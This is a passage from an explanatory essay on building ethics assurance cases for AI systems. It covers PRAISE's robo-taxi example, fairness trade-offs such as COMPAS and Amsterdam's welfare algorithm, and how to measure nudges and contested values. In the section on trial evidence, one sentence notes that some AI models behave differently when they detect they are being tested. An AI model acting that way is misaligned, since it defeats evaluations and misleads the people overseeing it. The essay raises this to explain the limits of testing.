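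The deployment phase considers clinicians, whom most work on fairness leaves out. They have to fit the tool into their day and may have to learn it without proper training. They may also take the blame when they follow a bad prediction or overrule a good one. If a hospital expects them to watch for signs that the tool is getting worse, Kaas and colleagues want the case to explain why this is fair, perhaps because the clinicians receive extra pay or have fewer other duties.

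This gives a much better account of fairness than one statistic does, but it is still only a guide to the claims a finished case would need. Kaas and colleagues call their map of those claims a proof of concept. Even a finished case would not settle whether anyone should use the tool. A tool could be fair and still do harm if it gave every group of patients equally bad advice and burdened no clinician unfairly.

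### Overall acceptability: the PRAISE argument

Porter and colleagues designed PRAISE to argue for the whole conclusion at once. They fix the general structure in advance, but want affected people to help fill it in and, if necessary, change it. Their example is a hypothetical fleet of robo-taxis that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places in a five-mile-wide area. The top-level claim is about using the taxis, but it also covers their design, because Porter and colleagues hold that using a system cannot be acceptable if it was developed unethically.

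The argument begins with separate parts, or modules, for benefits, harms and human autonomy, each of which produces a table (a "matrix"). The three tables are then used in a further module, on justice, to decide whether the overall arrangement is fair.

For the benefits table, Porter and colleagues list everyone who might gain from the taxis and what each group would gain. They classify each benefit, estimate how likely it is and how much it matters to the people who receive it, and plan to monitor it. A claim of cleaner air for residents, for example, needs evidence before the taxis arrive and measurements afterwards. Porter and colleagues quote Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". They suggest consulting people about how much a benefit matters to them, but acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure this.

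The harm module follows the same steps, with severity in place of importance. It resembles the hazard list in a safety case but covers much more, including anxiety, invasion of privacy, lost jobs and environmental damage. The authors argue that none of the harm is unjustified, but they don't have to eliminate every risk. The table records what remains after they introduce safeguards.

The autonomy module covers people near the taxis and possibly some of the workers who build them. Part of it is about their control over their own decisions. The service should not manipulate or deceive them, and they should be able to give informed consent. Where asking everyone is impractical, a trustworthy regulator could consent for them. The taxis should also respond to considerations these people would endorse. Porter and colleagues give the example of a lone passenger at night who doesn't want the taxi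 to stop for a drunk stag party. The rest is about physical control, such as being able to stop a malfunctioning taxi or get out of its way.

The table below combines simplified versions of all three, drawn mostly from Porter and colleagues' examples.

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | May have to share with people they would rather avoid |
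| Pedestrians | Safer streets, if the taxis drive well | Injury, especially if the taxis detect some groups poorly; being filmed | Cannot easily opt out |
| Local residents | Cleaner air | Loss of privacy; longer journeys to reach affordable transport | The service may push them into changing their habits |
| Human taxi drivers | None listed | Loss of work | None specified |
| Operator | Income | Financial, legal and reputational damage | Does not apply |

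### Justice and reflective equilibrium

The drivers' row shows why the justice module combines the tables. Porter and colleagues list human taxi drivers among the people at risk but not among the beneficiaries. Someone reading only the list of benefits would not notice that the drivers were missing, and someone reading only the list of harms might assume that they also benefited.

The first step in the justice module is to remove such combinations of roles. A group that bears only risk must receive some benefit or meaningful compensation. The drivers, for example, might get retraining or other work. A group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive more, and nobody at risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. The company can change the taxis, how it uses them or the streets they run on. If none of this works, Porter and colleagues provisionally assume that deploying the taxis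 would be unacceptable.

The next step is to check whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. Passengers as a whole may find travel easier while wheelchair users cannot get into the taxis. A popular service might also displace cheaper transport, so residents on low incomes would have to travel further to find a ride they can afford. The rows for "passengers" and "local residents" could obscure these groups, so the check depends on somebody knowing enough about the city to list them separately.

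The last step is a discussion among specialists from several disciplines and the affected groups or their trusted representatives. They use a procedure based on reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls used to work out principles of justice. In this method, a person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure, until the two fit together. In PRAISE, the participants also consider technical, financial and legal facts.

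In a hypothetical example, the participants start from the principle that the operator should compensate anyone who loses income because of the taxis. Someone points out that this includes the owner of an expensive car park by the station, and nobody thinks the owner deserves compensation. They narrow the principle to people who would struggle to find other work, which still protects the drivers. The council's lawyer then explains what the operator's contract can require, and the participants adjust the compensation scheme to fit.

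Porter and colleagues imagine a consensus with several conditions. The council publishes air-quality measurements and reconsiders the service if pollution exceeds an agreed threshold. The developers and the operator guarantee privacy, the streets become safer for vulnerable pedestrians, and the drivers receive compensation. Working through the tables could therefore improve the service even if the final claim remained in doubt.

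However, Porter and colleagues' procedure ends in a kind of agreement, whereas Rawls's ends in a kind of coherence. They say the group has reached equilibrium when nobody has to make unpalatable compromises to endorse the distribution. The taxi drivers might accept retraining because they expect to lose their jobs anyway, while still believing that the arrangement is unjust. Two people could also each have perfectly coherent views and disagree about the drivers.

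A transparency module supports all the others. It covers the decisions people made while developing the taxis and how the taxis work. Suppose the taxis repeatedly fail to hand over control to a remote operator in certain streets. Investigators would need to know why the developers chose particular training data, and the operator would need a clear warning in time to act. Porter and colleagues adapt the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, so the information should be truthful, relevant and clear, and there should be neither too little nor too much of it. They do not treat transparency as a principle equal to the other four, because publishing more information can sometimes hide bad intentions or weaken security.

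### Does agreement show that nobody could reasonably object?

Porter and colleagues make two inferences that are open to doubt. They infer from agreement among the participants that the distribution of benefits, risks and constraints is equitable, and from this that no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the taxis.

The participants may agree to something that other people could reasonably reject. Someone with a good objection may not have been invited. Porter and colleagues ask whether a case should include the miners who extract minerals for the electronics, the workers who label training images, and future generations. They warn that narrowing the scope to keep the work manageable can become "wilful myopia". The people who attend may also agree for poor reasons. A pedestrians' group that depends on the council for funding might not want to oppose the council's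 favourite project, or its representative might not understand the risk figures.

Disagreement is not conclusive either, because a participant who refuses every arrangement may be unreasonable. The others then have to decide whether the objection is justified. They cannot settle this by counting who agrees, and the objector is unlikely to accept their decision.

Even a fair distribution of benefits and risks may not make the taxis ethically acceptable. Scanlon's test compares objections to one arrangement with objections to its alternatives, so a resident might accept that the distribution is fair and still object that a better bus service would help more people at less risk. PRAISE's tables describe the proposed service and include alternatives mainly as adjustments to it, so a group discussing how to make the taxis acceptable may never seriously consider the buses.

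Porter and colleagues are aware of some of these dangers, and want adequate representation of the most vulnerable people at risk. They also want an independent party, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion aimed at a conclusion everyone affected could accept. They considered using Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose as if they did not know their own place in society, but doubted that real participants could do this. They thought it more practical to hold participants to a shared aim of finding something ethically acceptable.

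These safeguards make the agreement better evidence. If well-informed representatives of every group have looked hard for objections, felt free to raise them and found none that survived discussion, that is a good reason to think there is no reasonable objection. The argument is defeasible, like the argument from bench tests to a safe pump. But it depends on a warrant that PRAISE doesn't state explicitly, namely that if there were a reasonable objection, this group would have found it and taken it seriously. Including an ethicist in the discussion helps support that warrant, but the company may have chosen the ethicist, the representatives and the questions.

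Safety engineers have a similar problem with hazard lists, and PRAISE could use their partial solution. In the system safety part of the BIG Argument, Habli and colleagues attach a separate argument for confidence that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete. It covers how engineers generated, reviewed and updated the list. PRAISE already has an argument of this kind for its choice of ethical principles. Another could cover how the organisers chose the participants, which groups were missing, what information everyone had, and what happened to objections that the group rejected. Readers would then have a specific account to challenge, though they might still disagree about which objections were reasonable.

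Porter and colleagues present the robo-taxis only as an illustration and say that PRAISE needs trials on real systems. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* reports one such trial, on Dora, a system that talks to patients, and suggests that PRAISE could become a "gold standard".

### Joining ethics to engineering

PRAISE relies on other methods for most of the technical work. The University of York's *The BIG Argument* combines it with two of the university's engineering methods, SACE and AMLAS. PRAISE is at the top, and below it SACE provides an argument that the whole system is safe in its surroundings, including the people who operate it. Below that, AMLAS provides an argument about any machine-learning model with a specific purpose, such as recognising pedestrians. General-purpose models, such as large language models, have their own kind of argument, in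 which developers try to show that a model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes or that adequate controls are in place.

The aim is to let a reader trace an ethical claim down to a detail of the software. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The original system recommended large changes in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians treating the same patients made them in 3 per cent. The researchers changed the information the system used and added a penalty for large changes during training, and the system's figure fell to 8 per cent.

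A reader can thus trace the claim that "the system does not cause unjustified harm" to a dangerous change in dose, and from there to a term in the training formula. Eight per cent is far better than 35 per cent but still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. Engineering alone cannot settle whether that is good enough. The answer depends on why the system recommends the changes, how often clinicians would catch a bad one, and what patients gain from its other recommendations. The ethics argument at the top of the case has to weigh these factors, using facts supplied by the engineers.

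The connection works less well for other values. The engineering arguments in BIG are all about safety, so they support PRAISE's harm module much more than its other modules. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. They illustrate one possible approach with a robot that helps people dress at home and can control the curtains and heating. Specialists and stakeholders derive rules for the robot from values such as privacy, dignity and autonomy, and software can then help find rules that conflict. This resembles writing safety requirements but is less well established.

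### How far each claim is from a safety claim

Of the three claims, conformity is the closest to a safety claim. Supporting either one means breaking a requirement into smaller ones, testing the system against them and looking for gaps, and a reviewer can check most of this without deciding whether the requirement was a good one. The main difference is who wrote the requirement. A company claiming that a pump is acceptably safe has to meet an outside standard, but one claiming conformity may have written its own. A conformity case can therefore be as rigorous as a safety case and still give the public much less reason to accept the system.

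A fairness claim is less like a safety claim, because the people making it have to choose and defend a definition of fairness before they can test anything. Much of the remaining work is familiar from safety assurance. They can compare error rates between groups, inspect the training data and check that clinicians received training. Someone who prefers another definition can accept all these results and still reject the conclusion, but both sides will at least know that they disagree about the definition.

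A claim of overall acceptability is the furthest from a safety claim, although "ethically acceptable" sounds much like "acceptably safe". Supporting it requires identifying everyone affected, considering every kind of benefit and harm, and comparing gains and losses that have no common unit. It also requires showing that no reasonable objection remains, which neither a test nor a unanimous meeting can establish. A company that has shown only that its taxis put passengers first, as promised, has therefore done very little of the work needed to call them ethically acceptable.

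## Breaking the claim into parts when values conflict

An engineer can argue that an insulin pump is safe by going through its hazards one at a time, a method called decomposition. Suppose the pump has ten hazards, and after safeguards each leaves the patient with a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000. Each risk is small, but together they come to about 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's upper limit for members of the public. The safety case therefore also needs claims about the total risk, that the list of hazards is complete, and that no safeguard interferes with another.

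Burr and Leslie want a similar check on ethics cases. Reviewers would judge each item of evidence, then whether the evidence is enough to support each sub-claim, and finally whether the whole case is enough to support the top-level claim.

Breaking the claim into parts works for the pump because every hazard threatens the same thing, the patient's life or health, so the engineer can add the risks together. Reducing one risk usually doesn't affect the others, and a pump can injure someone in only a limited number of ways.

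Some parts of an ethics case can be divided just as well. Kaas and colleagues break the claim that a medical tool is fair into narrower claims, such as that it does not discriminate against patients, and break that down further into the claim that it does not discriminate against marginalised groups of patients. A hospital can also train its clinicians, explain the tool's predictions in plain language and appoint someone to monitor the tool, and none of these measures interferes with the others. The method has problems when making one sub-claim true makes another false.

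### Three kinds of fairness that cannot all hold

Suppose a hospital uses a tool like Kaas and colleagues' to predict which patients with diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Patients whom the tool flags start taking tablets that have some side effects. The hospital serves a poorer district and a richer one, and it wants to show that the tool treats them equally. Three sub-claims seem reasonable:

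- When the tool flags a patient, it is right equally often in both districts.
- It misses the same share of the patients who will become ill.
- It wrongly flags the same share of the patients who will stay well.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these generally cannot all be true if the illness is more common in one district. The proof rests on an equation that holds for any tool that sorts people into two classes:

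FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who will become ill.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who will become ill.
- **FNR**, the false-negative rate, is the share of patients who will become ill but whom the tool misses.
- **FPR**, the false-positive rate, is the share of patients who will stay well but whom the tool flags.

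The equation follows just from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the whole group that the tool wrongly flags. Dividing by 1 − p turns this into a share of the people who will stay well.

Suppose each district has 1,000 patients, with a base rate of 50 per cent in the poorer district and 20 per cent in the richer one. In both, the PPV is 80 per cent and the false-negative rate is 20 per cent, so the first two sub-claims are true.

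| | Poorer district | Richer district |
|---|---|---|
| Will become ill | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Of these, missed | 100 | 40 |
| Will stay well | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A patient who would have stayed well is four times as likely to be given unnecessary tablets in the poorer district as in the richer one. The tool performs equally well in both districts on the first two measures, so the whole difference comes from p / (1 − p), which is 1 in the poorer district and 1/4 in the richer one.

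The hospital can close this gap, but only by opening another.

| Equal in both districts | Unequal | Poorer district | Richer district |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and false-negative rate | False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| PPV and false-positive rate (5%) | False-negative rate | 80% | 20% |
| False-negative and false-positive rates (20%) | PPV | 80% | 50% |

Neither the middle row nor the bottom row seems an improvement. Clinicians could produce the middle row by ignoring three out of every four flags in the poorer district, chosen at random. That would leave 25 wrong flags and 100 correct ones, but 400 patients would become ill without treatment. The bottom row requires another 120 wrong flags in the richer district, so half of the patients taking tablets there would not need them.

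All three sub-claims can be true if the base rates are equal. They can also be true if the tool never raises a false alarm, since the false-positive rate is then zero everywhere. A tool could meet this second condition and still miss some patients, but real tools seldom come close to meeting it. A hospital can't quickly equalize the base rates either, though improving health in the poorer district might be the best remedy.

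Chouldechova applied the equation to the COMPAS reoffending scores. In records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39 per cent of white defendants. Since COMPAS had about the same PPV for both groups, its error rates had to differ. ProPublica and its critics were therefore both describing real features of the software, and no adjustment could have satisfied both. The base rates are open to question because recorded reoffending depends partly on whom the police arrest.

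Some philosophers doubt that fairness requires any of these equalities. Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that an algorithm can treat everybody fairly and still violate most statistical measures of fairness, including all three used here. He made an exception for calibration within groups, which requires that, in each group, about 70 per cent of the people given a 70 per cent risk turn out to be positive cases. If Hedden is right, the hospital can drop the three sub-claims and argue for calibration instead. But patients in the poorer district would still be taking more unnecessary tablets, and the hospital would have to explain why that isn't unfair.

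### Choosing a definition and defending it

Whoever writes the fairness case therefore has to choose which equality matters most and say why. The best choice depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. Chouldechova's analysis of unequal impact concerns defendants who receive stricter penalties if the software rates them as high-risk, so a false positive does serious harm. Courts sometimes use such scores to decide who gets help, and then missing someone who needs it may be the worse mistake. In the diabetes example, equal false-positive rates matter more if the tablets have severe side effects than if a flag leads only to an extra blood-pressure check.

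Amsterdam had to make such a choice when it built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, so a mistaken flag could be distressing. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation, the first version of the model flagged 44 per cent of the non-Dutch and 26 per cent of the Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, 33 per cent of the non-Dutch and 40 per cent of the Dutch had been flagged wrongly. The model could therefore be accused of bias against either group, depending on which error rate was used.

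The city chose a third measure, the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. It reasoned that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, whereas the share of flags that were wrong had more to do with the model's efficiency. An ethics case needs this kind of defence, and people can disagree with it. For example, the measure doesn't account for how many people in each group were innocent, so two groups could have the same score even if a much larger proportion of innocent people faced investigation in the group that had fewer of them.

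The city then reweighted the model's training records. This removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities on the chosen measure, but substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse relative to them. The equation rules out making all the rates equal, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

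In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The equation doesn't explain this reversal, and Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain it. In November the city announced that it was shelving the project. *Researchworthiness*, the tool's official record in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists three impact assessments, so the failure did not come from a lack of them. Even a well-defended definition of fairness has to hold up for groups its authors weren't concentrating on, and for next year's applicants.

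### Can a case contain a trade-off?

Defenders of ethics cases can point out that safety hazards interact too. A strict limit on an insulin pump's hourly dose protects against an overdose but may leave a feverish patient with too little insulin, and a more sensitive detector in a car may cause needless braking. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a system safety researcher's response to the International AI Safety Report, argues that AI systems are more than the sum of their technical and social parts, and that nobody can make them safe by working on the model alone. If so, examining hazards one at a time is not enough to establish safety either.

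This is a good reply, but the pump's conflict is easier to deal with. Both risks are to the same patient's health, so doctors can estimate which limit would do less harm. Engineers might remove the conflict by having the pump check the patient's glucose before applying the limit. They cannot remove the fairness conflict in this way while the base rates differ and the tool still raises false alarms.

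A better reply is that the author can include the trade-off in the case. The hospital can claim that the difference in false-positive rates is justified, rather than that the rates are equal. It might argue that the tablets' side effects are mild, that an untreated patient may have a stroke, and that patients from the poorer district preferred extra tablets to missed cases. These statements can all be true at once. PRAISE's justice module is designed for such reasoning, and Habli and colleagues also acknowledge trade-offs between safety and values such as privacy and equity.

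Unlike a claim about one hazard, the new sub-claim can only be assessed alongside the others. Burr and Leslie treat ethical principles as reasons for acting, which stronger reasons can override. For example, a clinician may restrict the freedom of someone with a severe mental disorder while still providing care in a way that respects that person's autonomy. An ethics case can therefore succeed even if the system serves some value imperfectly, provided that the author explains what outweighed that value. A checklist of principles leaves out this explanation.

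It also matters whether competing values appear in the same case. Burr and Leslie describe four ways to arrange fairness and explainability: fairness can support explainability, explainability can support fairness, they can sit side by side and share some sub-claims, or each can have its own case. They don't recommend one arrangement for every project. But separate cases are risky when the values compete. A fairness case might rely on detailed records of patients' ethnicity and income, and a privacy case on patients' consent to the collection of those records. Both could succeed without anyone asking whether the gain in fairness was worth the loss of privacy.

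Values also conflict whether or not anyone writes a case. COMPAS had unequal error rates before Chouldechova explained why, and a developer who has never heard of the equation still releases a tool that favours one definition of fairness over another. These conflicts are therefore no reason to avoid ethics cases, but the decomposition should include a claim about each serious conflict and an argument for how the author resolved it. With that change, decomposition transfers to ethics where people can at least compare what they are trading off.

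### Values with no common scale

The fairness conflict involves only mistakes about patients, but other conflicts are between values that people don't measure in the same units. Suppose an insulin pump sends the patient's glucose readings to its manufacturer, whose software warns of dangerous lows. Among 10,000 patients, this prevents 20 emergency hospital admissions a year. The manufacturer can also tell from the readings roughly when each patient eats, sleeps and exercises. It isn't obvious how many prevented admissions would make up for this loss of privacy.

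McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023), in *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, call such concerns incommensurable. For example, engineers measure safety by accident rates but air quality by quantities such as particle density. Mental harm also needs different measures from physical harm. Porter and colleagues say that the lack of defined measures is the main practical limitation of PRAISE, and add that there may be little information about conditions before the system was introduced.

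A test that the philosopher Joseph Raz suggested in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives some reason to doubt that better measurement would solve the problem. A committee could have all the facts about the pump and still be unable to say whether sharing the readings is better than keeping them private. If the two options were exactly equal in value, a slight improvement to one would make it the better option. But the committee would probably be just as unsure if sharing prevented 21 admissions instead of 20. If so, the options are not equal and neither is better, so there is no precise scale on which to place them.

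A safety engineer could answer that ALARP already weighs lives against money by putting a price on preventing harm. Researchers could try to price privacy too, perhaps by asking patients how large a discount they would want in return for their readings. But a patient who is short of money might accept very little, and most patients would find it hard to predict what a manufacturer could do with years of data. It can be hard to agree even on how much worse one mistake is than another by the same tool. Chouldechova cites estimates that wrongly rating a future reoffender as low-risk is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as the opposite error.

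People can still choose sensibly without a common scale. McDermid and colleagues imagine a city that wants to replace its 50 diesel buses with self-driving electric vehicles. A person travelling alone might feel safer in a vehicle of their own, while a large family doesn't want to split up. The planners use tables to compare how different mixes of vehicles would affect each group. If one mix is worse than another in every respect, the council can reject it without deciding how much clean air is worth relative to peace of mind. The council has to use its judgement to choose among the remaining options. The ethics case can give the council's reasons for its choice, but the sub-claims don't determine which option is right.

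### Where does the list end?

A safety engineer can never be certain that a list of hazards is complete, but can search for them systematically. In a Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), a team applies prompts such as "more", "less" and "none" to each thing a system does. For an insulin pump, these prompts quickly lead to too much insulin, too little and none. The search is manageable because the team knows it is looking for injuries and can trace how the pump might cause them.

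PRAISE uses ethical principles as prompts. Porter and colleagues list six broad groups who might bear risk from the robo-taxis and eight kinds of harm, which gives up to 48 combinations of group and harm, without considering benefits or autonomy. The principles don't cover responsibility, which Porter and colleagues leave for a separate argument, partly because it involves complicated legal questions. They expect trust and solidarity to follow if the taxis satisfy the other principles, which is plausible but would need evidence.

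Setting a boundary is harder still. Limiting a safety case to a stated setting works well because most of the injuries it deals with happen there. Many of the ethical objections to a robo-taxi concern events elsewhere, which a description of the city and its streets would exclude. McDermid and colleagues cite an estimate that mining a tonne of lithium for batteries emits 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide. They also warn that technologies that make roads safer may rely on rare-earth metals whose extraction exploits poorer countries and harms future generations.

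To keep the work manageable, they propose that engineers focus on concerns that the system's design can affect and the engineers can control or influence. For example, a company that makes electric cars doesn't decide how a country generates electricity, so governments have to address that, perhaps by limiting a car's lifetime carbon footprint. The rule is a sensible way to divide the work, but much depends on what counts as influence. A taxi company doesn't run the mine, but it may be able to choose a battery supplier that buys from a better one. If the company, the supplier and the government each decide that the mine is someone else's concern, none of their cases will cover it.

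Burr and Leslie suggest a possible remedy, in which each organisation writes its own part of the case and signs a contract making it legally accountable for its claims. The battery supplier would then have to vouch for conditions at the mine. They note that researchers have not yet worked out how to divide even safety cases this way. Contracts also would not help with people who will live near the mine in fifty years, because nobody can consult them or predict their circumstances in detail.

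An author who can't cover all this can narrow the top-level claim. A company might argue only that its taxis treat people in the city acceptably, and state that it has not examined the mine. That claim would be much easier to support, and a council could still use it when deciding whether to grant a licence. But if the company claims that nobody affected could reasonably object to the service, its case must also address the miners' objections, because the miners are affected too.

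## What counts as evidence for an ethical claim

Engineers who test an insulin pump 300 times without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 per cent of trials. This follows from the statistical "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures.

### What clean trials can show

Suppose the pump fails in a share p of trials. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want the failure rate at which such a clean record would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

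(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is close to 3/n. For 300 trials the exact figure is 0.99 per cent.

Under the same rule, supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same in every trial, that one result has no bearing on the next, that the trials resemble real use, and that testers notice every failure. Engineers can get close to meeting these assumptions when they test a pump, but it is harder with AI systems.

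Suppose a chatbot's 300 test questions cover only 30 situations, each worded ten ways. If the chatbot responds the same way to all ten wordings, the developer has run only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10 per cent. The chance of failure also changes when the developer updates the model or when users start trying to make it misbehave. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, whereas a pump does so only if someone designs it to.

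For an ethical claim, the most problematic assumption is that testers notice every failure. Testers can all recognize an overdose, but they may disagree about what counts as an invasion of privacy or a manipulative message, and they cannot count these failures until they agree.

### Measuring an undue nudge

One sub-claim in PRAISE is that the system does not "unduly nudge or coerce" people. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option while leaving the others open.

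Suppose the robo-taxi app offers a shared ride and a private ride that costs £2 more, and preselects the private one. To measure the effect, the operator shows the preselection to 1,000 passengers chosen at random and shows another 1,000 the same screen with nothing selected. In the first group, 60 per cent take the private ride, compared with 45 per cent in the second. The preselection therefore changes about 15 choices in every 100, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 19.

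This is good evidence of a nudge, as strong as the evidence from many bench tests. But the sub-claim is about undue nudges, and "undue" could mean several things.

| What might make the nudge undue | What the operator could measure | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| It works only because passengers don't notice it | How much of the effect remains once the app explains the preselection | Percentage points |
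| It leads to choices passengers wouldn't endorse on reflection | How many wish, a week later, that they had shared | Per cent |
| It costs passengers more than the private ride is worth to them | The extra fare minus what they would willingly pay for privacy | Pounds |
| It works best on people who are least able to resist it | The difference in effect between, say, people with poor eyesight and everyone else | Percentage points |

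The app might do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For instance, the effect might vanish once the app explains it, even though hardly anybody regrets the ride.

None of the measures has an accepted threshold either. The threshold can't be zero, because the app has to list the rides in some order, and the order will probably influence somebody. Anyone who calls the nudge acceptable has to say how much influence is too much, and no regulator has published a limit equivalent to HSE's 1 in 10,000.

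The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has studied related kinds of influence: how persuasive chatbots are, how a user's phrasing affects a model's tendency to flatter or agree, and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Such studies could supply evidence for an ethics case, but a persuasion score would not distinguish a good argument from a manipulative one that changed as many minds.

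### Does the measure capture the concept?

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies ideas from the social sciences to this kind of problem. It distinguishes a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from the measure researchers use to infer it. For example, teacher effectiveness is a construct, and changes in pupils' test scores are one measure of it. A measure should be reliable, giving similar results when nothing relevant has changed, and valid, which roughly means that it captures what it is supposed to capture.

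An experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on one such measure and 96 the following year. Teachers rarely change that much in a year, so the score was probably unreliable.

A measure can also be invalid in a less visible way. Some American healthcare providers used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that the sickest patients would cost the most. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of one such model, which found that only 18 per cent of the selected patients were black and that black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy.

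The preselection experiment could go wrong in the same way. Some passengers don't care whether they share and will accept whatever the app suggests. If they account for most of the 15-point effect, the operator has mainly measured indifference, and the nudge may not threaten anyone's autonomy much. Interviews with passengers might reveal this. The operator should also consider the effects of being judged by the measure. Jacobs and Wallach report that schools manipulated their scores and that teachers taught to the test. An operator judged on preselected options might switch to a countdown timer, which the experiment wouldn't detect.

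The problems described so far are technical. Researchers could expose the error in the healthcare software because they could check patients' health separately, and hardly anyone disputes that kidney failure is an illness. But Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict. They argue that the COMPAS dispute was about which understanding of fairness to uphold, although it looked like a disagreement about statistics. Conducting the dispute in mathematical terms hid that choice from the people it affected most.

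People disagree about what "undue" means in the same way. The operator can't use a better experiment to settle whether passengers' regret matters more than their awareness, because people who disagree about that want to measure different things.

Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to state which understanding of a contested concept they are measuring. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, similarly warn that metrics may mischaracterise unfairness if researchers don't first define it systematically. The operator could make the sub-claim testable by defining a nudge as undue if more than one in ten passengers regret the result.

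Porter and colleagues admit that PRAISE still lacks settled measures of non-physical harm, constraints on autonomy, non-financial benefits, and the "right amount" of information for the transparency argument. They suggest recording the uncertainty in PRAISE's three tables so that the people deliberating about justice can take it into account. This is more honest than inventing a number, but if most of the entries are uncertain, the participants will rely far more on their own judgement than on evidence.

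A safety case can usually rest on deaths and injuries, which people count in much the same way whatever their politics. Safety engineers don't have perfect measures either. They find stress harder to measure than injury, and even a person's height depends on whether one includes shoes, as Jacobs and Wallach point out.

### Why evidence needs a normative premise

Suppose everyone agrees on how to measure passengers' regret. The argument about the app might then go as follows:

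1. Three in ten passengers who take the preselected ride later wish they had shared.
2. A nudge is undue if more than one in ten of the people who follow it later regret it.
3. The preselection is therefore an undue nudge.

The first statement is evidence, while the second is a normative premise, a statement about what is right, wrong or acceptable. A reader can accept the first, reject the second and deny the conclusion without contradicting themselves. More surveys would make the first statement more certain but would not establish the second. The point goes back to David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step.

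Safety cases need a normative premise too, but their authors can usually take it from the regulator, as they do with ALARP.

Burr and Leslie want claims about normative goals, like technical claims, to be "warranted given the available evidence". This requires the case to include moral reasons as well as findings. *E-LENS* brings in the moral reasons at the start. It borrows a hazard analysis method that defines a "loss" as any outcome stakeholders find unacceptable, and it counts loss of fairness as one. Once stakeholders have identified a loss, engineers can look for the sequences of events that lead to it, much as they would for an overdose. But this analysis doesn't show that the stakeholders were right to call the outcome a loss.

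Some philosophers have tried to derive moral conclusions from facts alone. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", it follows that Jones ought to pay. Critics replied that this follows only if people ought to keep their promises. Searle's example still suggests that an ethics case might take its premises from institutions such as promising, whose rules nearly everyone accepts. If the taxi company has promised never to sell passengers' travel records, evidence that it sells them is enough to convince most readers that it is acting wrongly.

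The law can also supply premises. Under Britain's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, a customer generally doesn't have to pay for an optional extra that the seller preselected. If the app had added a £2 charge for a quieter carriage to every ride, it would be hard to argue that this was an acceptable nudge. It is less clear that the regulations cover a choice between two kinds of ride.

If neither a promise nor a law settles the matter, the author has to support the premise by comparing it with judgements about clear cases, answering objections, and asking passengers which kinds of influence they mind. Passengers' answers are evidence of what they accept, which is not the same as what is acceptable, but they may also contain reasons the author hadn't thought of.

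Evidence can sometimes settle an ethical sub-claim without an agreed definition. If the app hid the shared ride three screens down, most passengers regretted choosing the private one, and the design mainly affected people with poor eyesight, the nudge would be undue under every definition in the table. If the preselection changed one choice in 10,000 and nobody minded, it would be hard to find a definition that made it undue. Authors can therefore test a claim against several definitions and report which ones it holds under. The choice of definition matters most for cases between these extremes, which probably include the 15-point effect.

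### What AI models judge wrong and what they do

An ethics case for an AI model that carries out long tasks on its own may include a claim about conduct, such as that the model will not harm outsiders to finish a job. The easiest way to gather evidence is to ask the model thousands of moral questions and compare its answers with those of a panel of people.

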